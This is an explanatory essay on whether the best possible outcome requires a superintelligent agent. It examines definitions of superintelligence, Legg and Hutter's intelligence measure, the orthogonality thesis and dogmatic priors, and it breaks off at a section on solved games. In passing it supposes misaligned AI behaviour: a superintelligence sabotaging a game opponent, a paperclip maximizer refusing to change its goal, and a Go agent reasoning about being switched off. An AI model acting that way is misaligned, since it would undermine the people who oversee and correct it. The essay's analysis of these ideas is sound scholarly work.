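# Must the best possible outcome be produced by a superintelligent agent?

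## What do "superintelligent agent" and "best possible outcome" mean?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The term is used mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, but a superintelligence need not be a computer. The best possible outcome, a notion from ethics and decision theory, is the one that ranks highest among all the ways things could go. Neither definition refers to the other. If a superintelligence were instead defined as whatever brings about the best possible outcome, that outcome would require a superintelligence by definition, and the question would seem to be settled.

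Whether that inference holds depends on what "superintelligent" and "best possible" mean. "Superintelligent" can mean a level of skill or something close to omnipotence. "Best possible" relies on unstated assumptions about what is possible and whose ranking of outcomes counts.

### Superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers still quote this definition. Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.

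In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and he counted social skills, creativity in science and "general wisdom" among the fields. He left open what it is made of (a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

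The 2014 wording suits this question better because it has no list of fields. A reader could take "general wisdom" to include knowing what is worth wanting, in which case a superintelligence would have good aims by definition. When cognitive performance is the only criterion, "superintelligence" describes an ability and implies nothing about results or values.

Public debate uses looser standards, and they vary. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, released a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026; the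 website copy is dated later than the launch), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A signatory writing in Asia Times described the AI companies' goal as systems that significantly outperform all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system that beat everybody at 60% of cognitive tasks and was hopeless at the rest would meet the announcement's definition but fall well short of Bostrom's.

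None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions because it expects them to advance its aims. We can imagine a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly and has no other aims. A superintelligent agent has this intelligence and also acts on its own aims.

### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define general ability exactly. They reduced a long list of definitions of intelligence, most of them from psychologists, to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that phrase mathematically.

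In their setting, a system and its environment take turns. The environment gives the system an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The system responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads come up. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best rule is to guess "one" every time. A player who noticed after many rounds that the coins were biased would switch to another guess.

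What the formula scores is the rule by which a system picks its actions. Legg and Hutter call this rule the agent, but they admit any function from the history so far to the next action, even a program that prints the digits of the square root of *e*. "Policy" is a safer word: a rule that gives an action for every situation a system may meet. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

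The symbols are less forbidding than they look.

- μ (mu) is one environment. Formally it is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate, provided that the rewards in each never add up to more than 1.
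- V is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways the exchange might run. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
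- Σ (capital sigma) means "add up over all the environments in E", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

So a policy scores well if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, with the simplest counting most. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. It is also the most disputed part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical problem is that no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable".

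The formula captures the generality in Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns very high reward in the chess environment but gets a very low overall score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner scores higher if it keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. AIXI, a theoretical policy that no computer could run, gets the highest score. It considers every environment in E, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

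V is *expected* reward, and Legg and Hutter use a story to show why. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots the player who says it. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer *ex ante*, judged by what the player knew when choosing, even though "no" was better *ex post*, judged by what in fact happened. A measure of intelligence grades choices ex ante, so an agent with a perfect score can still get a bad result.

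### Superhuman and optimal

AIXI is the best there could be by its own measure. The definitions of superintelligence ask for something more modest, as a ladder of performance helps to show. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry for people who work on AI alignment, grades a machine's performance within a domain, meaning a class of problems:

| Level | Performance in the domain |
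|---|---|
| Optimal | Nothing could do better |
| Strongly superhuman | Well ahead of every human |
| Weakly superhuman | Usually ahead of every human, and always ahead of most of them |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in places and worse in others |
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |

The top row, "optimal", compares the machine with the best result the problem permits, while every other row compares it with people.

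An optimal agent need not outperform humans. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and an attentive adult can learn to play perfectly, so a program that never makes a mistake is optimal but no better than that adult. In chess, the best programs beat every human by a wide margin, but nobody has worked out what perfect play from the opening position looks like, so nobody can say that the programs play optimally. Optimal behaviour can also require no skill. Legg and Hutter describe an enormously complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever an agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing.

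Yudkowsky counts a system as superintelligent if it is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The "at least optimal" is there for games like noughts and crosses, where there is no room to be superhuman. (In a real game that it badly wanted to win, he notes, a superintelligence might sabotage its opponent. The room the game is played in offers more moves than the grid does.)

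He says that such a system would not know everything and could not achieve every outcome that someone can describe. But he expects that no human could find a better plan for achieving the system's goals than the one it follows. He also expects its estimates to be better than those of human groups as well as individuals, which is a higher standard than Good's comparison of his machine with any one man. This standard is high, but it still compares the system with people, and there may be better plans that neither has thought of. A system could therefore be superintelligent by any of these definitions and still not be optimal at producing good futures, or at anything else that has no known upper limit on performance.

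### Ability and aims

A system can also fall short of the best outcome because it is trying to do something else. People who work on AI safety distinguish capability, which is how well a system can achieve aims, from alignment, which is whether its aims are the ones we want achieved. The standard statement of this distinction is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and one whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

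The case for the thesis starts from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A search for good means can serve any end, even a silly one. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is truly worth doing and be moved to do it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation that comes from its beliefs about value. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or its construction might be so alien that it has no beliefs or desires in the human sense, but still steers toward a goal.

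Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and he may well be right, but the man could still plan his life flawlessly, and that is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

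This wins the argument partly by definition, as someone who thinks that seeing what matters is part of being intelligent will object. But the sand-counter is still possible even if we don't call it intelligent, and a machine with extraordinary planning skill and a worthless goal would be just as effective.

The thesis has exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have. Bostrom warns that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give such an agent the goal one has in mind.

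### The best possible outcome

An outcome is a complete course of events, including how its end state came about. Suppose two histories end with the same prosperous planet, but one got there by consent and the other by conquest. These are different outcomes, and most people would not rank them equally.

Calling an outcome the best possible presupposes three things:

1. a feasible set, which is the collection of outcomes that count as possible (given the laws of physics, say, or given what people today could bring about);
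2. a ranking of those outcomes from better to worse;
3. a top member, an outcome in the set that is at least as good as every other outcome in it.

If F is the feasible set and ≽ means "is at least as good as", the best possible outcome, or optimum, is an x* in F such that x* ≽ x for every x in F. If two outcomes are equally good and no feasible outcome is better, both are optimal.

Suppose a town has enough money for a clinic, a school or a bridge, and the council ranks them in that order. The best possible outcome is the clinic. If a grant then pays for both the clinic and the school, the best possible outcome changes, even though nobody's values have. It changes again if an election brings in councillors who care most about traffic, with the same money available. The third presupposition, that there is a top-ranked outcome, holds here because a fully ranked short list always has one. There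 may be none if there are infinitely many outcomes or if the ranking leaves some of them uncompared.

Nowhere in this definition is there a mention of intelligence, or of anyone who brings the optimum about. Any link between the optimum and superintelligent agents has to come from a further claim, and people make at least three, often in the same breath:

- **Necessity:** only a superintelligent agent could produce the optimum.
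- **Sufficiency:** a superintelligent agent would produce the optimum.
- **Presence:** the optimum has superintelligent agents in it.

A superintelligent agent could be necessary for the best possible outcome without being sufficient for it. Even if only a surgeon could save a certain patient, it doesn't follow that any surgeon in the building will. The sand-counter is a superintelligent agent, but it wouldn't pursue the best possible outcome unless that outcome involved a lot of counting. An agent could also be sufficient without being necessary, just as a helicopter would get walkers down from a mountain even if they might also get down by the footpath.

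The presence claim is about what the best future is like, while the other two are about what could or would cause it. A superintelligent agent might build the best possible world and then switch itself off for good. Or ordinary people might bring about that world by themselves, and superintelligent beings might appear in it centuries later and live well there. If an outcome includes its history, an agent that produced the best outcome is automatically part of it, if only as its cause. To be worth debating, the presence claim must therefore mean that the best future would have superintelligent agents living or working in it, whoever brought it about.

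## Does defining superintelligence by the best outcome empty the concept?

People may define a word however they like, so there is nothing improper in using "superintelligence" for whatever brings about the best possible outcome. The trouble is what this does to the necessity claim, that only a superintelligent agent could produce the optimum. The argument against the definition has no standard statement, but a reconstruction needs only five steps:

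1. Suppose that "superintelligence" means "whatever brings about the best possible outcome".
2. Someone claims that only a superintelligence could bring about the best possible outcome.
3. Put the definition in place of the word, and the claim becomes: only something that brings about the best possible outcome could bring about the best possible outcome.
4. This is true however the world works. It is true if a machine brings about the best outcome, and equally true if a parliament or a run of good harvests does.
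5. The claim therefore rules nothing out, and it gives us no reason to expect that the best outcome will take an intellect of any kind.

Defining superintelligence by the best outcome trivialises the claim that only a superintelligent agent can produce that outcome. The claim becomes true by definition, so we learn nothing about the world from it. The definition also trivialises the sufficiency claim, which then amounts to saying that whatever brings about the best outcome brings about the best outcome.

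Suppose a hospital uses "superdoctor" to mean whatever cures the patient. By that definition, only a superdoctor can cure Mrs Jones's cold. But her cold will clear up by itself within a week, so the superdoctor is her immune system. The hospital goes wrong only if its managers agree that she needs a superdoctor and then hire the most brilliant physician in the country, because they are then using the word in a different sense from the one that made the claim true.

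In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vinding (2018) criticizes a similar shift in meaning in arguments about AI. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then more intelligence means more of every ability by definition, but it doesn't follow that more of what IQ tests measure would improve every ability. Vinding compares the shift to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a safe claim when challenged and returns to an ambitious one afterward. He doesn't object to the broad definition as long as its users are clear about how much it differs from raw cognitive power.

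How we define superintelligence can affect decisions about money and risk. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) discusses the proposal that we should accept worse climate change in the short term in order to develop a superintelligence, which would then solve climate change. If "superintelligence" means whatever solves such problems, the claim that it would solve climate change is true by definition and gives no reason to accept the worse climate change. The chapter first examines what people take a superintelligence to be and then whether such a thing could deliver the benefits, so the definition doesn't settle the second question in advance.

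A defender of the definition might say she meant the stronger claim that a superintelligence is whatever *would* bring about the best outcome in any situation. The necessity claim then has content, but it is false, because something could bring about the best outcome in our situation while being useless in others.

### What the definition misclassifies

Defining superintelligence by the best outcome is a poor way to distinguish what is superintelligent from what isn't. This is a more serious problem than the emptiness of the resulting claim, which does little harm if everyone remembers that the claim is empty.

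Suppose the best possible outcome on a small island is that people leave the last nesting pair of a rare seabird alone. A boulder rolls across the only path to the nest, and nobody gets through. By this definition, the boulder is a superintelligence as far as the island goes. It still qualifies even though the birds had to nest there and the cliff had to crumble, because anything that contributes to an outcome depends on other causes. If an outcome is a complete course of events, the best one will have billions of causes, including the grandparents of everyone who took part. To pick out one of them as the superintelligence, we would have to add that it foresaw the result or aimed at it, and then the definition would no longer be only about results.

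It would also be impossible to know, until history was over, that a system had brought about the best complete course of events. A government that prohibited superintelligence in this sense could therefore never prove an offence, and it would be prohibiting the best possible outcome.

The definition also excludes agents that anybody would call brilliant. Bostrom's sand-counting agent does not qualify because it has the wrong goal. A surgeon with perfect judgement and excellent aims does not qualify if lightning cuts the power halfway through the operation.

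General definitions of agency face a version of this problem. If an agent is a system whose behaviour steers its surroundings toward some result, then "unsuccessful agent" sounds like a contradiction. But a program that calculates which action best serves its goal is still the same program after its connections to the outside world are cut, even though it now achieves nothing. It could also fail because its sensors don't detect what its goal concerns, because the world is too complicated for any model it could form, or because an opponent works out its goal and arranges the opposite. In all these cases the failure comes from the surroundings, so a definition based on internal structure can still count the program as an agent. A definition of superintelligence needs the same allowance, because unfavourable surroundings don't make an agent less intelligent.

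The definition also puts a machine that secured 99.9% of the value the future could hold in the same class as a toaster, since neither produces the best outcome. We could instead grade systems by how close the outcome comes to the best one. But then a toaster in a world where things were going to turn out well anyway would get a higher grade than a superb planner in a world that was already doomed.

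### Mixing capability with alignment

The most serious problem with this definition is that it merges capability with alignment, which makes a misaligned superintelligence a contradiction in terms. A highly capable misaligned machine would be just as dangerous under another name, but we would have lost the usual word for warning people about it.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) goes some way toward such a merger. It proposes to test superintelligent agents' moral competence by how they behave toward much weaker agents. This may be worth testing, but an agent that understood weaker agents perfectly and exploited them would fail because of its behavior, and its failure would not be evidence of low intelligence. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes superintelligence in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as AI that goes far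 beyond human performance, and adds "humanist" as a further condition that a superintelligence might or might not meet.

The confusion also appears in ordinary discussion. A 2022 online essay about the long-run future asked readers how good they expected the future to be in several scenarios. In one, people had solved every problem involved in aiming superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want. In another, they had built and deployed superintelligent AI without aiming it properly. A reader complained that the first question amounted to asking how likely a good outcome is if we have a machine that makes good outcomes. A contributor to the essay largely agreed. He expected most people to agree that the first scenario would turn out about as well as possible, and thought most of the remaining disagreement would come from different understandings of words like "ideally" and "good". He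 kept the question as a baseline because those differences could affect the other answers.

He didn't accept the complaint about the second scenario, because an AI that does something other than exactly what we wanted might do something quite similar or something wildly different, and the result could be more or less bad accordingly. This seems right, since knowing that an AI is misaligned, meaning that it isn't aiming at what we want, doesn't tell us how much that matters. Even the first scenario isn't quite empty, because a perfectly aligned machine could still lack the power to do what people wanted.

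The same reply imagines an alien that wants only to fill the universe with computing hardware. The alien builds an AI that does this because the AI wants to calculate pi. The contributor would call the AI accidentally aligned with the alien, rather than misaligned with lucky results. This usage makes alignment depend partly on what happens, so intelligence isn't the only concept that people are tempted to define by results.

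A second exchange concerned a definition based on a thought experiment. *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky 2016) asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could make any outcome happen just by choosing it. If the program would then do harm, Yudkowsky argued, only its ignorance and weakness had been holding it back, and its designers should have written a different one. An AI passes this "Omni Test" if we should expect it to stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely even then. Somebody later defined superintelligent AI as AI that is much smarter and faster than humans and almost passes the test. This puzzled a reader, because the test is about whether an AI would *stay aligned* if its powers grew without limit, whatever its powers are now. The writer replied that he had meant an AI that was almost omnipotent, aligned or not, and corrected the wording,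 which had mistakenly made good behaviour part of the definition.

### Best by the agent's own standard

One way to repair the definition is to judge an agent only by its own goals. A superintelligence would then be an agent that brings about the outcome *it* ranks highest, so the sand-counter could qualify. The standard representation of such a ranking is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

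Unfortunately, utility functions are too easy to come by. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any policy whatever. If π is the policy, h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function awards a point each time the system does what it was going to do anyway. Nothing can score better than a point every time, so the system maximizes U perfectly. (The recipe needs a small correction if the system's behaviour can end the game early, because it might then do better by stepping out of line once and staying around to collect more points. If a system gets nothing further after its first departure from π, the loophole closes.)

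A rock perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards doing nothing. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the similar example of a twitching creature, whose twitching could be exactly what it wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that whole history above all others. If a superintelligence is something that perfectly achieves its own goals, and any goal that fits its behaviour counts as its own, then everything is a superintelligence.

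The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met the same problem when they studied how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. A reward that is the same whatever happens makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. An observer needs some reason beyond the behaviour itself to reject it.

Shah was responding to coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a sensible agent's choices must fit some utility function. Suppose you would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. A trader could make all three swaps with you, leaving you with the fruit you started with and three pence poorer. Some people went on to conclude from such arguments that advanced AI would be *goal-directed*, meaning, roughly, that it would consistently do whatever made certain outcomes more likely.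 *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's objection: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but some behaviour isn't goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also disputes Shah's conclusion, arguing that the coherence arguments do describe a force toward goal-directed behaviour.

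A common reply to Shah is that developers judge their machines by results, which would weed out a machine that kept paying to end up back where it started. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people train machines, and the mere existence of a utility function is not evidence for it.

We might rescue the repair by being stricter about what counts as a goal. Suppose we allow only utility functions that depend on where things end up. A rock placed at A stays there instead of going to B, so A must be at least as good as B. It would also stay at B, so B must be at least as good as A. The only functions that fit are constant ones, which give every place the same number. If we also disallow those, as Ng and Russell's problem suggests we should, the rock no longer qualifies.

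Restricting utility functions to end states excludes the rock, but it also gives two identical prosperous planets the same value, even if one became prosperous by consent and the other by conquest. A function over complete histories can value them differently, but allowing such functions lets the rock count as superintelligent again. So we need other evidence of what a system is aiming at, such as how it works inside or how its behaviour changes when we move the obstacles.

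Even with that evidence, the repaired definition measures what is best by the agent's own standard. A sand-counter that reached the highest possible count would be a complete success. The repair therefore removes the link to the best possible outcome that the original definition was meant to guarantee, unless the agent's standard happens to be the right one.

### Best on average

We could instead judge a system by how it does across many worlds, so that the result doesn't depend on bad luck or on a boulder being in the right place at the right time. The most careful attempt at this is Legg and Hutter's measure, a weighted sum of rewards across all computable environments. A superintelligence in the extreme sense would be a policy with the highest possible score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that a policy has this score exactly when it is Bayes optimal, which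 means that it gets the highest expected reward an agent could get if it started out believing in each environment to the degree given by the weights.

The answer then depends on the weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure an environment's complexity. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. For some purposes the choice hardly matters. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of every shortest description by at most a fixed amount.

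Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI, the policy with the top score, has no such protection. Their main construction is a *dogmatic prior*, a set of starting weights that frightens AIXI into obedience. It works like this:

1. Pick any policy that a computer could run, for example "do nothing".
2. Invent an environment that looks exactly like the usual mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows this policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives a reward of zero for ever after. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
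3. Give the threatening environment nearly all the weight, and leave a small share for the usual mixture.
4. Let AIXI loose. While it obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so it never learns anything that would make it doubt the threat.

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with a small number ε (epsilon) setting the share left for the usual mixture, the comparison that AIXI makes at each step is

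$$\text{value of disobeying} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon \;<\; \text{value of obeying}.$$

If ε = 0.01, the threat has about 99% of the weight, so disobeying is worth at most about 0.0099, even if the usual mixture would then give perfect rewards. AIXI will keep doing nothing unless it expects that to earn almost no reward (0.01 or less).

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones. A policy that gets every third digit right earns an average reward of one third. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy will stick to it and do worse than guessing by coin toss, which earns one half on average.

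The intelligence score therefore depends on the weighting. An AIXI built on one set of weights can score as close as you like to the minimum on another. We can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the test's weights to make it fail. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to hell, every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever, and this environment has 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Weights can also be chosen to bring any policy that a computer could run very close to the top score. One such policy is to do nothing, so under some weights the rock again counts as highly intelligent.

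Leike and Hutter agree that the Turing machines behind their examples are unnatural, which is a reason to reject such perverse weights, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One earlier attempt tried to single out a machine by comparing how easily different machines can simulate each other, but the mathematics has no solution. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring a short translation between the chosen machine and some reference machine. This limits how perverse the weights can be, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine. So the repaired definition has real content once we have fixed the weights, and it is far from trivial that a given policy scores well on them. But we can't call the highest-scoring policy *the* most intelligent one without defending the choice of weights.

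We could try to avoid weights altogether. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't set AIXI apart. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions in some situation. Some environment leads to the first such situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. B does worse than A there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy, however foolish, has enough of them to rule out any such rival.

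They find one other criterion neither trivial nor impossible, but it has a flaw. It requires the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could get from its current situation to shrink to zero, on average, in the long run. An agent can meet this criterion by walking into a trap where every option is bad. Once stuck, it is doing as well as it still can, so there is no gap. It would be optimal by this standard but far from the best outcome that was once available.

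Even with perfectly chosen weights, doing best on average would differ from doing best in our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents certainly do better on Earth than the "universal AI" that AIXI represents, because they start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth. Google's self-driving system, for example, would drive a car better than universal AI, though it would be hopeless at anything else. The best possible outcome is the best of the outcomes that are feasible for *us*, and the agent with the best average across all computable worlds may not be the one most likely to produce it.

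### Better than people

The remaining repair is to go back to comparing machines with people, as Good, Bostrom and most later writers do, and to leave results out of the definition. That definition is vague in places, but it isn't empty, because it excludes the rock, includes the sealed-off genius and the sand-counter, and allows a system to be more or less superintelligent.

It also means that the necessity claim needs an argument. "Only a superintelligence could bring about the best possible outcome" now means that nothing less than a vastly superhuman intellect could do it. That might be true, but someone has to show that the best feasible outcome requires solving problems that people and their institutions never could, and that nothing unintelligent, such as a lucky accident or a table of ready-made answers, could bring it about either. The sufficiency claim needs an argument too, about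 the machine's aims and its power to carry them out.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the best-known argument for worrying about AI similarly shifts between two meanings of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) reports this objection, which they made the same year. As they state the argument, its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

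Müller and Cannon say that the first premise is about *general* intelligence, meaning cognitive abilities that are at least human-level in every relevant respect. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at reasoning toward whatever goal one has. A general superintelligence would also be better than us at ethics, since ethics is surely one of Bostrom's "domains of interest". It would realize that killing everybody to make paperclips is wrong and change its goal. If so, no single machine can fit both premises, because the first requires superhuman abilities, including in ethics, and the second requires blindness to ethics.

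Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But a paperclip maximizer considering whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal could judge only by the number of paperclips. It normally wouldn't switch, because switching would mean fewer paperclips. His exception is a machine kidnapped by a more powerful AI that loves ecosystems. The kidnapper threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because it expects more paperclips that way.

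Müller and Cannon also ask why a superintelligent Go-playing agent should be able to think "I can't win if someone turns me off" but not "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts, but that greater intelligence partly means being less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer Go wins", then killing everybody has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine is right to reject the thought. If it means something independent of the machine's goal, such as "more violations of the Ten Commandments", the machine might well accept the thought.

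This is a good reply, but part of it also works by definition. A biologist once asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more and switch to protecting them. He answered that a machine that did so wouldn't have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". That is correct, given what he means by a goal. But it makes "a true paperclip maximizer would not be converted by moral argument" true by definition, like the claim about the superdoctor. It doesn't show whether the machines people build will be true maximizers of anything. Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody wants, raises issues here that he hasn't settled. He thinks the two-meanings charge doesn't defeat the argument for risk, but it seems to make that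 argument depend more on how real machines come to have goals.

Comparing machines with people doesn't get rid of values either. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. When we call behaviour intelligent, we describe it and also say that it is good in some way. They find such judgements throughout the definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives other kinds of work less importance. One proposed test is whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested having it walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while some researchers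 leave out physical tasks.

They also recall an old worry about IQ tests that resembles the trivialisation argument. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. If only an intelligence test can show that intelligence tests work, a high score proves only that someone is good at taking them.

Bostrom's wording is open to the same criticism, because "domains of interest" must be of interest to somebody. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, no definition of superintelligence will be free of values. But judging which abilities matter is different from judging which futures are good, and only the second would tie intelligence to the best possible outcome. For example, a system could meet OpenAI's definition by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, even if its owners used it to ruin everybody else.

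## Can the best outcome come about without an intelligent agent?

The easiest way to test the claim that only a superintelligent agent can produce the best possible outcome is to look for an optimum produced by something with no intelligence. There are many examples among small problems.

### Twenty choices

Suppose an outcome depends only on twenty yes-or-no choices, made one after another. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers, and exactly one leads to the best outcome. A machine reads a paper tape with twenty positions, answering "yes" wherever there is a hole and "no" wherever there isn't. If the holes are in the right places, the machine brings about the best possible outcome, and a superintelligence could do no better.

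The tape produces the same result whether an engineer worked out where to put the holes or a mouse chewed them. The mouse is unlikely to get them right, because a random tape has one chance in 1,048,576 of being correct. Someone who could restart the situation with a new random tape each time would need about a million tries on average.

If a situation has 1,000 versions, each with a different best sequence, a fixed tape can be best in at most one of them, but a machine with a lookup table can get the best outcome every time if someone tells it which version it is in. A table with a row for each version and twenty yes-or-no answers in each row takes up only 20,000 bits, about as much as a page of typing. The machine just looks up the right row, without predicting anything or comparing any options.

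A table can work even when the world responds to each choice. Suppose one of two things happens after each choice, and the best next choice depends on everything that has happened so far. The table then needs one entry for the first choice, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of 1,048,575 entries for all twenty choices. That would fit in about 131 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

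A table becomes too large to build when the situation has many features that matter. With 300 features, each either present or absent, there are 2<sup>300</sup> possible situations, and the table needs a row for each. That is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> rows, or roughly twenty billion for every atom in the observable universe, using a common estimate of 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even a black-and-white picture only 20 dots wide and 15 dots high has 300 features.

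This doesn't yet show that the machine must think. If the best answer to each question is "yes" exactly when the matching feature is present, twenty wires running from sensors to outputs will produce the best outcome in all 2<sup>300</sup> situations. A short rule can replace an enormous table when the situations follow a pattern. Most possible tables have no pattern, since there are far more tables than short rules, but the real world has many patterns. The harder cases have more complicated patterns, and there are theorems about when success across such cases requires a model of the world.

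### Solved games

Some board games can be played optimally by looking up each move. Mathematicians call a game solved when they have proved what happens if both sides play perfectly.

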